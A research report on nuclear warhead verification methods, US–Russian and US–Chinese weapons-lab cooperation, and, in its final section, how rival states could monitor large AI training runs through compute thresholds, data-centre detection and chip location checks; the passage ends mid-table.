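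*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) reports that a jointly designed information barrier gave the right answer all four times it was used, and that the inspectors could follow the bomb's core from start to finish. But seals peeled off the painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal. A shroud might have concealed a container for smuggling material out. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts, and some could take measurements unsupervised.

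Two larger problems remained. The hosts supplied all the equipment for the secure area, and nobody authenticated it during the exercise. The measurements also could not prove that the object was an Odin bomb. The barrier confirmed that the agreed type of radioactive material was present, and documents with serial numbers gave the inspectors some reassurance, but a host that planned to cheat could have forged the documents. Both teams still finished with high confidence that they had met their obligations.

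A second exercise, in December 2010, went less smoothly. The Norwegians inspected a site at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, where the hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help. The hosts withheld the building plans and wouldn't explain how the containers were made. The inspectors left unsure what the building was for, and could not work out where someone might divert material or how to use a radiation detector there. Rules on explosives and fire hindered them more than they had expected.

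The difference between the two exercises suggests that some of the confidence in 2009 came from the hosts' friendliness. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, warns that inspectors may mistake trust in their hosts for confidence in the evidence. A mock dismantlement that the United States and Britain ran in 2010 and 2011 provides similar evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that participants in that exercise could easily lose confidence in the process. The exercise was part of a partnership that the U.S. Department of Energy's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2017) traces from 2000 to 2015.

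British and Norwegian engineers tested their barrier with real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. They then improved its accuracy and tested it on standard samples in 2014. They wrote the software twice, once in a high-level language and once in code much closer to machine instructions, to see which was easier to authenticate. By 2015 the barrier could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the two governments still called it a research tool and said using it at a real site would be challenging.

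The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) brought many more countries into this work. Switzerland and the United States' *International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024), on file at the United Nations, marks the Partnership's first ten years and lists 30 participating states, including the United States, Britain and France. The Partnership began with paper studies of how to monitor dismantlement, then moved to exercises and equipment demonstrations. IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* reports that participants walked through an imaginary dismantlement and concluded that existing ideas offered a path to multilateral monitoring, although tough challenges remained.

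The Partnership has trained people from states with little experience of warheads. It has had less success with China and Russia, the countries whose agreement would matter most. Both attended the first phase, from 2015 to 2017, as observers but did not join the second, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

An information barrier protects a secret that the equipment has already recorded. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording it. Their method borrows the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

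Glaser and colleagues illustrate the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. She fills ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large, secret number of marbles in both buckets of a pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that their contents match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in each bucket. If the totals are equal, the bags almost certainly held the same number. Bob can't work out that number because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

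For warheads, the marbles become neutrons. A beam passes through the object into an array of detectors, and the thicker or denser parts let fewer neutrons through. The resulting image would reveal the design. The host therefore preloads each detector, out of the inspector's sight, with the number of counts that a genuine warhead would remove from the beam. If *r* neutrons would register behind a certain part of the warhead, and *N*<sub>max</sub> would register with nothing in the way, then:

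$$\underbrace{(N_{\max} - r)}_{\text{preload}} + \underbrace{r}_{\text{through the warhead}} = N_{\max}$$

In the 2014 simulations, *N*<sub>max</sub> was 5,000. Suppose a detector behind a thin part of the warhead would record 3,000 neutrons and one behind a thick part 1,000. The host preloads the first with 2,000 counts and the second with 4,000. After the measurement both show 5,000, and so does every other detector. The inspector sees a flat image, the same as if no warhead had been in the beam.

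The counts will not be exactly 5,000, because neutrons arrive at random. The typical deviation for such counts is the square root of the expected number, here √5,000, or about 71 counts (1.4%). About two thirds of the detectors should show between 4,929 and 5,071.

This noise must not give the secret away either. The preload comes from a neutron source too, so it also fluctuates. The variances of the preload and the beam count add up to (5,000 − *r*) + *r* = 5,000 whatever the value of *r*, so the noise is the same behind thick and thin parts. If the host could load exactly 4,000 counts, only the 1,000 neutrons from the beam would fluctuate, by about 32. After enough inspections, an inspector could work out the secret from the size of the fluctuations.

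A fake warhead would change the neutron counts. If removing material let 1,200 neutrons through instead of 1,000, the detector would show about 5,200 instead of the expected 5,000, an excess of 2.8 standard deviations. In an array of several hundred detectors, one or two would deviate that much by chance, so the parties must agree on a statistical test for the whole image. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) simulates subtler cheating, such as removing 543 grams of tungsten, or 7% of the total, from a ring inside the test object.

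A host could try to cheat by preloading the detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the inspector randomly chooses which preloaded set to use with the reference warhead and which to use with the object under test. If the host prepares one honest set and one set that matches the fake, there is a 50% chance that each is used with the object the host intended. The chance of that happening five rounds in a row is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

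These odds assume that a mismatch always shows up. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, allow for a chance *β* that it does not. For *n* objects including the reference, they find that a cheating host escapes in one round with a probability of at most:

$$\frac{1}{n} + \beta\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

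With ten objects and a *β* of 10%, this is 19%. A second independent round would reduce it to about 4%. Cheating is also risky for the host because a mismatch leaves an image that may reveal something about the real design.

An honest host runs the same risk if its staff put a warhead in the wrong position. Glaser and Goldston suggest photographing the detectors but leaving the film undeveloped while the host checks the detectors in private. The host would release the detectors only if they revealed nothing. The inspector could then compare them with the developed photographs to check that the host had not altered them.

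### From simulation to steel cubes

Philippe and colleagues tested the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They used tubes of gel containing tiny superheated droplets, which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. A camera counts the bubbles, so there are no detector electronics for the host to tamper with. In place of a warhead, they put a pattern of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes in front of seven detectors.

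The team added the bubble counts from ten exposures, for a total of 1,191. Counting noise alone would have been about 35 bubbles (2.9%), but errors in the calibration and in the image of the reference object raised the expected noise to about 54 (4.6%).

| Object under test | Chance of a deviation at least this large from a genuine object |
|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 47% |
| Pattern swapped left to right | Practically zero |
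| One steel cube added | Practically zero |
| One steel cube removed | Practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The method easily detected three of the four fakes. The fourth was harder to detect, and it is more realistic because a careful cheat would choose a replacement that blocks nearly as many neutrons as the original. An inspector who raised the alarm at the level needed to catch it would falsely accuse an honest host about once in 77 tests. Philippe and colleagues recommend a tighter criterion or repeated tests, and more counts would help too. They also say the method still needs to be tested with nuclear material and with neutrons of other energies.

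Slower neutrons may be better at exposing a change of material. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) reports simulations with epithermal neutrons, which particular isotopes absorb strongly at particular energies. It leaves open how differences between individual objects would affect the method. Two genuine warheads of the same type are never quite identical, and the differences might cause a false alarm, or show up in the image and reveal something about the design to the inspector.

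Zero-knowledge comparison does not solve the initialization problem, because it proves only that an object matches the reference. It also cannot find a warhead the host has hidden elsewhere.

### What inspectors have used so far

The methods differ greatly in how far they have got:

| Method | Most advanced use or test | Used under a treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and cameras | Routine IAEA inspections | Yes, for civilian nuclear material |
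| Neutron counts outside a missile canister | Inspections at Soviet missile bases | Yes, to tell an SS-25 from an SS-20 under the INF Treaty |
| Attributes behind an information barrier | A weapon component in the United States; plutonium sources at Sarov and Dounreay | No |
| Zero-knowledge comparison with preloaded bubble detectors | Steel and aluminium cubes at Princeton | No |

The methods that treaties use reveal the least about a warhead, and no treaty has yet required inspectors to confirm that an object is a warhead. American and Russian specialists made some progress on tracking warheads once they were in the monitoring system. Pregenzer and Dreicer list trials of automated monitoring at a Russian test site, for storage in 2005 and for transport in 2007. A trial of the whole chain was planned for March 2009, but the project ended in December 2008.

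Some of the effort in 2026 went into preparing negotiators. After the Vienna workshop on warhead verification, Mayhew and colleagues urged governments to support more such exercises, the IPNDV and a United Nations group of governmental experts. UNIDIR's expert panel on disarmament verification will present six policy memos in Geneva on 10 December, according to *Exploring verification pathways* (2026).

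## What came of technical contacts between rival states?

When Sarov demonstrated AVNG in 2009, American and Russian weapons scientists had been working together for 17 years, mostly on matters other than verification. The same American laboratories had tried to build similar ties with China's weapons designers. Sandia had also been bringing together people from rival countries, such as India and Pakistan, to study agreements that their governments had not made. The three efforts fared very differently:

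| | United States and Russia | United States and China | Cooperative Monitoring Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep Soviet weapons, material and expertise from spreading | Promote arms-control technology and better protection of nuclear material | Show rivals how they could monitor a future agreement |
| Participants | Thousands of specialists, mainly from six weapons institutes | Scientists from three American weapons laboratories, China's weapons academy and a civilian institute | Scholars, retired officers, officials and students |
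| Money | Mostly American | Each side contributed, and no money went to China | Mostly American |
| Most concrete result | Better security at institutes and warhead stores | A demonstration of security equipment near Beijing | Explosives detectors at a border crossing with Jordan |
| End | December 2014 | 1999 | Still operating |

### Joint science and warhead stores in Russia

The collapse of the Soviet Union put at risk thousands of nuclear weapons and enough material to make tens of thousands more, according to *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* (Roth 2016). President George H. W. Bush worried that some scientists might sell their knowledge to Iran or Iraq. In December 1991 his energy secretary met Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997. Stanford FSI's *Renewing ties among American and Russian nuclear scientists* reports that Hecker suggested asking the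 Russian laboratory directors what it would take "to keep your guys home".

The directors of Sarov and Snezhinsk visited Livermore and Los Alamos in February 1992, and two weeks later the American directors flew to Russia. Hecker (2017) recalls that Yuli Khariton, the scientific leader of the Soviet bomb programme, was waiting for them when they landed. Some of the scientists had already met at the joint tests of 1988, and in 1990 both Soviet institutes had let in a few American colleagues and given them lists of possible projects. Alla Kassianova's PONARS Eurasia memo, *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Lab-to-Lab Cooperation*, explains that the Russians were especially eager because secrecy had made them "invisible observers" of their own fields for decades.

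On 22 September 1993, scientists from Los Alamos and Sarov carried out their first joint experiment, using explosives to produce a very strong magnetic field. They continued such experiments for 15 years. Roth reports that these two laboratories alone produced more than 400 papers and conference presentations. At first the American laboratories paid Russian scientists directly from their research budgets. Later the money came mostly from government programmes for disarmament and for moving weapons workers into civilian jobs.

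Many participants think the science made the security work possible. Hecker makes this case in *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), a two-volume collection he edited, with accounts by more than 100 Americans and Russians. His *Epilogue* to the collection describes how research gave the scientists a reason to respect one another before they took up more sensitive subjects. Lindemuth, one of the Los Alamos physicists involved, also writes in *U.S.–Russian Nuclear Cooperation and the CTBT* (2009) that unclassified research created the conditions for work on nuclear materials.

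According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Timeline*, Hecker signed the first contracts for protecting and accounting for nuclear material in June 1994, nine months after the first experiment. American and Russian teams then looked for weaknesses at nuclear sites, designed equipment and improved the physical security. This timing is consistent with technical contacts having led to the security work, but there could also be a simpler explanation, that the United States offered to pay for improvements Russia could not afford.

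The work at Russian naval bases is stronger evidence of trust than warm recollections are. Admiral Vladimir Kuroyedov, the navy's commander-in-chief, allowed staff from American weapons laboratories into sites that stored warheads. At first the Russians admitted only a few Americans at a time, and they insisted on keeping the work secret. Byron Gardner, who led the American side of the upgrades, recalled that his team could not tell even colleagues at the laboratories what it was doing. The navy got something valuable in return, but Kuroyedov took a serious risk by giving Americans this access.

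### How the Russian contacts ended

The contacts were declining years before the two governments broke them off. An agreement on warhead safety and security lapsed in 2005 because Russia chose not to extend it. In 2010 Russia decided to leave an international centre in Moscow that funded civilian work by weapons scientists, and in June 2013 it declined to renew the agreement that covered most American threat-reduction projects. By then Russia's nuclear security had improved considerably, and Russia Matters points to the need to replace the donor-recipient relationship with an equal partnership.

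The two governments also had different priorities, with Washington most interested in securing Russian nuclear material and Moscow preferring joint science and nuclear energy. They signed an agreement in September 2013 that might have covered both, but Russia seized Crimea a few months later. An article for the Stanley Foundation recounts that the United States put the agreement on hold and froze exchanges between nuclear scientists. Moscow then gave notice that most joint security projects would stop at the end of 2014. On 16 December officials held a ceremony near Sarov to mark the end of the work on protecting nuclear material.

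Politics also disrupted plans for a joint history of the cooperation. Hecker had planned to publish *Doomed to Cooperate* with Evgeny Avrorin of Snezhinsk and Rady Ilkaev of Sarov, in English and Russian. In 2015 Avrorin and Ilkaev told him that political circumstances no longer allowed a single book, and they prepared a separate Russian edition instead. The three men had known one another for more than 20 years and there is no sign that they had fallen out, but their personal trust gave them no power over what their governments permitted.

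Hecker's *Epilogue* states that none of the West's fears about the Russian complex came true over the two decades: there was no serious nuclear accident, only a minimal loss of material, little leakage of expertise, and no stolen weapon. This is a remarkable record if it is right, but it is hard to say how much credit the laboratories deserve, because Russia had its own guards and security services and its economy eventually recovered. The claim about lost material also depends on the accuracy of Russian records. Vladimir Yuferev, a scientist at Sarov, argued in the same collection that Russia's accounting systems still needed strengthening, and a weak system might not detect a small theft.

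The physical upgrades are better established, and Roth thinks the risk of nuclear terrorism would probably be significantly higher without them. But maintaining equipment and paying guards takes money, and Yuferev expected Russian spending on nuclear security to fall once the cooperation ended.

### Weapons scientists in China

American and Chinese weapons scientists met long before they had a formal programme. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, starts with a Chinese delegation that came to Los Alamos in July 1978. One member, the physicist Yang Fujia, had little-known ties to China's weapons programme and spent the next 16 years arranging visits. In 1982 he got Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, into the Lop Nur test site, where no Westerner had been before. His hosts agreed to let Agnew keep some rock samples, which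 he gave to Los Alamos scientists who wanted to know how the rock would affect seismic signals.

Five more Americans toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites in 1990. Hecker writes that the Chinese knew that only two of them were full weapons scientists. The other three worked in or with foreign intelligence analysis. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), what American visitors learned about the geology and depth of the test tunnels later let the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely. The Chinese got less access in return. When a delegation asked to see the Nevada test site in 1994, the Department of Energy refused.

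That July, Robert Einhorn of the State Department authorised a regular exchange between the three American weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts, chiefly the China Academy of Engineering Physics. Yang advised Hecker that he could deal with the academy's director if he came as a scientist, but would have to go through the military commission in Beijing if he came as an official, with "no mixing" of the two.

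Hecker spent a week at Mianyang and in Beijing that October with four colleagues. He found the Chinese scientists candid, and they told him they wanted a few more nuclear tests before a test ban. They did not tell him that they were carrying one out that week. The test, at Lop Nur on 7 October, helped China develop a new generation of warheads. Hecker learned about it later. He does not present their silence as a betrayal, and it probably wasn't one, since American weapons scientists would hardly have told Chinese guests about a secret test either. The visit does show that scientists can be candid about science while revealing little about military plans.

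The programme was small and closely supervised. Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, explains that officials from six American agencies oversaw it and that the Chinese received no money. Prindle managed Sandia's part. The State Department kept the programme to arms control and nonproliferation, and workshops began in 1996. The main activities were:

- **Protecting nuclear material.** In the summer of 1998 the two sides demonstrated a complete security system in a vault at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian institute near Beijing. The Chinese supplied the room, the nuclear material and the instruments for measuring it. The Americans supplied intrusion sensors, an alarm computer and accounting software.
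- **Export controls.** At a workshop in August 1997, Americans explained how weapons scientists help their government decide which technologies to control. Eighteen people from Mianyang travelled 28 hours to attend. The Chinese government issued new rules on nuclear exports the same week, so the workshop can hardly have caused them.
- **Test-ban monitoring.** Livermore and Los Alamos began comparing computer models with a Chinese weapons institute, to work out where radioactive material in the air had come from.

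The Chinese institutes were more cautious about seismology. In 1996 the Americans proposed recording mining explosions in both countries, which would have made such explosions easier to distinguish from nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because the data might help outsiders work out the yields of its past explosions. This fear was reasonable, given what the Americans had done with their visits to Lop Nur.

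Hecker thinks Washington's restrictions also weakened the programme. He had wanted to start with unclassified science, as in Russia, and move on to warhead safety later. As the programme took on material security and brought in civilian institutes, Los Alamos lost the ties it had built with Chinese weapons designers. The Americans had chosen a subject that mattered to them but was marginal to most of the people they wanted to know. Hu Side, a former head of the weapons academy, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related matters.

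### The Cox Report and what followed

In 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had passed missile technology to China. That October the committee extended its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. An informant had approached the CIA in Taiwan in 1995 with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, a modern American submarine-launched warhead, and some information about six other warheads. The committee finished a classified report in January 1999, and on 6 March the *New York Times* reported that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos.

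The case against Lee largely collapsed. Prosecutors charged him with moving a huge amount of restricted data to an insecure computer, but never with espionage. They persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information, and the judge apologised to him. In 2000 the *New York Times* admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards. Hecker has little sympathy for Lee and calls his security violations egregious, but he points out that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

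However, a government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded in April 1999 that China had obtained American secrets by spying. China had at least basic design information on several warheads, including the W88, and the panel found that this had probably helped it focus on the most promising lines of development. The panel thought China had more likely used the information in its own designs than copied American ones. It found no sign that the stolen information had yet changed the weapons China deployed. Nobody has publicly established where the W88 information came from.

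The exchange programme cannot have been the source of what the informant brought in 1995, because its workshops started in 1996. Earlier contacts are harder to rule out, since Chinese weapons scientists had visited Los Alamos in 1988 and all three laboratories in early 1994. Scientific contact had also led to a leak before. In 1997 another physicist, Peter Lee, pleaded guilty to disclosing classified information on laser fusion to Chinese scientists during a trip to Beijing in 1985, while he was working at Los Alamos. The government had declassified the information by the time it charged him.

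The Cox committee suggested that American and Chinese weapons scientists had been meeting without proper controls. The reply *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* maintains that elaborate controls had been in place from the start. Prindle's account of the oversight, published before the scandal, supports this. Scholars at Stanford also criticised the Cox Report for factual errors and unwarranted conclusions. The programme still ended, as American agencies discouraged further contact and the Chinese government broke off relations with the Department of Energy's laboratories.

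Hu Side was ready to start again in 2004, but General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's weapons research, wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, the head of the NNSA, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", and Qian would not compromise. Hu told Hecker that many people in China also believed the Cox Report, and that the founders of China's weapons programme felt humiliated when even friends and relatives seemed to think they had stolen their designs.

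Cooperation on civilian nuclear security recovered. American and Chinese specialists held another demonstration at the atomic energy institute in 2005, and before the 2008 Olympics they improved the protection of 11 facilities that held radioactive sources. In 2011 the two governments agreed to build a Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security in Beijing, where Chinese and foreign specialists could train. It opened in March 2016. This cooperation did not restore the link between the weapons laboratories, however. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang called for restoring that link, starting with less sensitive activities, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

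Hecker believes the cooperation greatly improved security at all of China's nuclear sites, including military ones, because the civilian institute passed on what it had learned. But in the same account he admits he is not sure how much the military sites adopted. The second statement is safer to rely on, since the Americans could no longer visit to check.

After leaving Los Alamos, Hecker kept in touch with Chinese weapons scientists through workshops run by Stanford University. He also visited North Korea every year from 2004 to 2010. After each trip he discussed what he had seen with Hu and his colleagues in Beijing, who could interpret it by comparing it with the early years of China's own programme. Hecker says this helped both sides to assess North Korea's capabilities, but that his reports had little effect on American policy. Brad Roberts reviewed several series of Track 1.5 talks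 with China in 2020 and similarly concluded that they had improved each side's understanding of the other's doctrine and terminology, but had not produced lasting changes in policy or much reduced the mistrust between the two countries.

### India, Pakistan and the Middle East

Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center worked mostly with people who had no official agreement to carry out. Biringer and colleagues argued in 1997 that experiments could come before an agreement. In the process, neighbouring states would get used to the equipment and learn which problems were specific to their region, and their technical staff would already know one another when diplomats started to negotiate.

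From 1998 the Center invited scholars from opposing countries to write studies together. Some were retired officers, and Biringer recalls visitors discovering that they might once have shot at each other. Betsill, Littlefield and colleagues, in *Fostering Nonproliferation in South Asia*, describe many of the Indian and Pakistani projects. Most ended with a proposal:

| Subject | What the visitors or their partners did | How far it went |
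|---|---|---|
| Missiles | Nazir Kamal and Pravin Sawhney suggested ways to make missile programmes more open (1998) | Published study |
| Aerial monitoring | Two retired air marshals proposed flights with minimal intrusion (1998) | Published study |
| Siachen Glacier | Two retired brigadiers planned a monitored withdrawal and a research station (2007) | Published study |
| The sea | Two retired admirals proposed joint projects on boundaries, trade, fishermen and coast-guard communications (2004) | Study, alongside unofficial talks between retired naval officers |
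| River pollution | Scientists sampled water in a shared river basin and exchanged the results online | Data exchange among researchers |

The water project is the only one in the table that collected and shared any data. It met much of Sandia's standard for cooperative monitoring, though its subject threatened nobody's security. The Center also worked on sensors for borders, including the one between India and Pakistan, and tested seismic detectors, radar and thermal cameras in the New Mexico desert. Betsill and colleagues do not report that either country installed such a system on that border.

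India and Pakistan adopted two measures that resemble the scholars' ideas. On 3 October 2005 they agreed to notify each other before testing ballistic missiles and to set up a communication link between their coast guards. The admirals had proposed the coast-guard link only a year earlier, which suggests that the Center may have had some influence. But the governments had already promised in 1999 to announce missile tests, and they were holding regular official talks by 2004. Betsill and colleagues had good reason to report a success, but they do not credit the Center with either measure. The studies may have helped officials work out the details, or may have had no effect.

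Between 25 and 30 graduate students and teachers from India attended a four-week summer programme each year, and nearly 30 Pakistani fellows had done research projects at Sandia by 2016. They learned about nuclear security and safeguards. Attendance figures don't show how they used this knowledge when they went home, or whether it changed how they saw the other country.

In the Middle East, the Center did help put equipment into use. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center promotes global security for 20 years* describes how the Center's work with Israel and Jordan led to explosives detectors at the Allenby Bridge crossing in 2004, which let people and goods cross faster with fewer intrusive searches. This was a practical success, though the detectors screened travellers and did not monitor either government's compliance with an agreement. The Center also helped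 found the Middle East Scientific Institute for Security in Amman, which offers training and works on the technical side of regional security.

An earlier project, in 1998 and 1999, had encouraged Israel and a partner to share weather data. Its organisers chose weather because it was harmless, and hoped that the participants would get used to exchanging data and meeting to discuss them. Israeli-Palestinian violence interrupted the project in 2000. In Sandia Lab News' *Cooperative Monitoring Center bridges technology, policy to address security issues*, Arian Pregenzer, one of the Center's founders, concluded from this that the habit of cooperation might carry over to other subjects, but only if the governments were already engaged in a political process that could use it.

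### Did the contacts build trust?

Nearly all the evidence comes from people who took part. Hecker started two of the programmes and edited the main history of one of them, and most of what is known about the Center comes from Sandia's employees. People who found the work pointless, or who distrusted their foreign colleagues throughout, had less reason to write about it. Roth and the historian Zuoyue Wang are more detached. Wang finds that scientists can promote arms-control discussions effectively, but also stresses the tensions that arise when technical and political questions mix.

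People's actions are better evidence of trust than their memories of how they felt. Russian officers let Americans into warhead storage sites, and scientists at Los Alamos and Sarov kept running experiments together for 15 years. This suggests that they had come to trust one another, at least within agreed limits. In another case, the limit was seismic data, which the Chinese institute refused to share.

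Trust between scientists did little to change what governments thought of each other. The crisis over Ukraine ended the Russian contacts, which were by far the largest, at a time when, by the participants' own reasoning, the two countries most needed people who could talk to each other. But scientists who already know one another can start work quickly once politicians want something done, as they did in 1992. That may be the most a government should expect from such contacts.

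The Russian programme succeeded and the Chinese one failed, but this may not be because only the Russian one began with science. Russia badly needed money, and its scientists had nearly as much experience as the Americans. China received no money and had conducted fewer than 50 nuclear tests, against more than 1,000 by the United States, so it had more to learn from any exchange. A scandal also ended the Chinese programme after only about three years of joint work.

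### Did the contacts leak knowledge?

Russian participants insist that they protected their secrets. Several told Kassianova that they "always knew where the boundary was", and one who vetted projects recalls in *Doomed to Cooperate* being able to tell immediately which were possible. But Russian institutes were also working with China, which was awkward for the American programme. In May 1993 a team from Snezhinsk went to Mianyang to calibrate pressure sensors useful in weapons research, and the two countries' weapons institutes were still cooperating in 2020. Russian institutes were sharing some of their expertise with China, which already had nuclear weapons, while the United States was paying to stop that expertise from spreading.

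China also gained from its American contacts, by Hecker's own account. He believes Chinese visitors cared less about particular warheads than about how American laboratories recruited people, organised research and used experiments to check computer codes. When testing stopped in 1996, the academy rebuilt itself along similar lines. The exchanges were only one of several sources, since much of what it needed was in the open literature or came back with Chinese scientists who had trained in the United States. But this sort of knowledge has military value, and classification rules don't stop it from spreading because none of it is secret.

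Against this, the United States got a close look at one of the world's most secretive weapons programmes, better estimates of Chinese yields, and some influence over how China guards its nuclear material. Hecker thinks that was a good bargain. The Jeremiah panel was more cautious. It advised the government to make a separate assessment of what each side was gaining from laboratory contacts with China and Russia, and noted the contacts' possible value for weapons safety and nonproliferation. Hecker says Washington ignored this part of its findings. The dispute has since resumed in much the same form, with a recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, accusing the Department of Energy of letting China exploit American research through scientific collaboration.

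## Which parts of AI development could rival states monitor?

Governments have decades of practice at counting missiles but none at checking how much computing a rival has put into an AI model. Sandia's four-step method is a reasonable way to work out what such checks would require, because it leaves the choice of equipment until last.

### A promise to declare large training runs

In a training run, a developer passes huge amounts of data through an AI model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any run that uses more than a set amount of compute, and let the other monitor it.

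Daley assumes that both governments expect to keep developing AI, would like some warning of what the other is doing, and do not expect a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A state that did expect this would have little reason to sign an agreement, because advance warning would help its rival catch up.

The agreement would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computer clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for managed access if the two did not match. The agreement would not cap anything, and would work much like the notices of troop manoeuvres that European states promised one another at Helsinki in 1975.

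The drafters then need a threshold. The compute in a training run is the number of chips *N*, multiplied by their top speed *s*, the share of that speed they actually reach *u*, and the time *t*. Take 10,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of their top speed. Over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, they perform:

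$$C = N s u t = 10^{4} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.776 \times 10^{6} \approx 3.1 \times 10^{25} \text{ operations}$$

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international rules on AI. Four of them set a limit above which training would be illegal, and these limits range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. With the same assumptions about speed, that range covers very different facilities:

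| Threshold (operations) | Time for 10,000 chips to reach it | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 3 days | 320 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 29 days | 3,200 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 9–10 months | 32,000 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 8 years | 320,000 |

Suppose the two governments set the limit at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so that the 90-day run in the example needs a declaration. They must also define a run, because a laboratory could otherwise split the work into four stages of 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and declare none of them. The limit should therefore apply to the total compute that went into a model, including the compute used for any earlier model it was built from. One of the proposals also sets a lower limit, 10<sup>23</sup>, for further training of a finished model.

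### What monitors could look for

The sample agreement has five main observables:

| Observable | Signature | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Serial numbers, and signed replies to electronic messages | Someone could steal the key that signs the replies |
| Data centres | Cooling towers and large chillers | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Electric power | A high load that barely changes between day and night | Some factories and cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern |
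| Network traffic | The amount and timing of data passing between chips | New training methods need less traffic |
| Records of computation | Codes calculated from saved models, data and software | Hidden chips leave no records |

A large AI data centre is easy to spot from its cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat, and at that scale operators usually remove it with cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres, and few ordinary buildings of that size have a cooling tower. Smaller sites are harder to spot, because 1,000 chips can be cooled with air-cooled chillers like those at a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

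Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts. They rely mainly on one image classifier, which found every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. This is a small test, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But a 10-megawatt detection limit would be a problem for the sample agreement, because a state could break a 10<sup>25</sup> threshold in 90 days with 3,200 chips, which draw only about 3 megawatts. Breaking a 10<sup>27</sup> threshold in the same time would take about 320 megawatts and be far harder to hide.

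Monitors could also track the chips themselves. To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a millisecond cannot be more than 150 kilometres from the server. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, see the key as the main weakness. Someone who extracted it could move the chip and leave a small computer in the declared building to reply in its place.

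Companies and governments are already working on location checks for AI chips, mostly to stop smuggling. Nvidia plans to require them of some cloud companies outside the United States, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), but it has given no start date. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is usually enough to identify the country but not the building. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ways to check the location, user and use of exported chips that the US government could have in place in about a year. The United States would be checking its own exports, so China would gain no equivalent way to monitor chips in the United States.

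### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

Sandia's last step is to compare monitoring options. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) groups these into three complementary approaches, called oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The names suggest that oversight relies on people with access, such as inspectors, proof on evidence that a verifier can check by calculation, and infrastructure on the chips, cables and sensors that control or record the computing.

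Many earlier proposals roughly fit this scheme. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six layers of verification and argue that each could eventually verify compliance on its own. Three layers use people and belong under oversight. The other three combine infrastructure with proof, because they use hardware to collect data and then analyse it to check the operator's declarations.

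| Approach | Layers in Baker and colleagues | Mechanisms in Scher and Thiergart | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Whistleblowers, staff interviews, national intelligence | Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Usable now if the host grants access |
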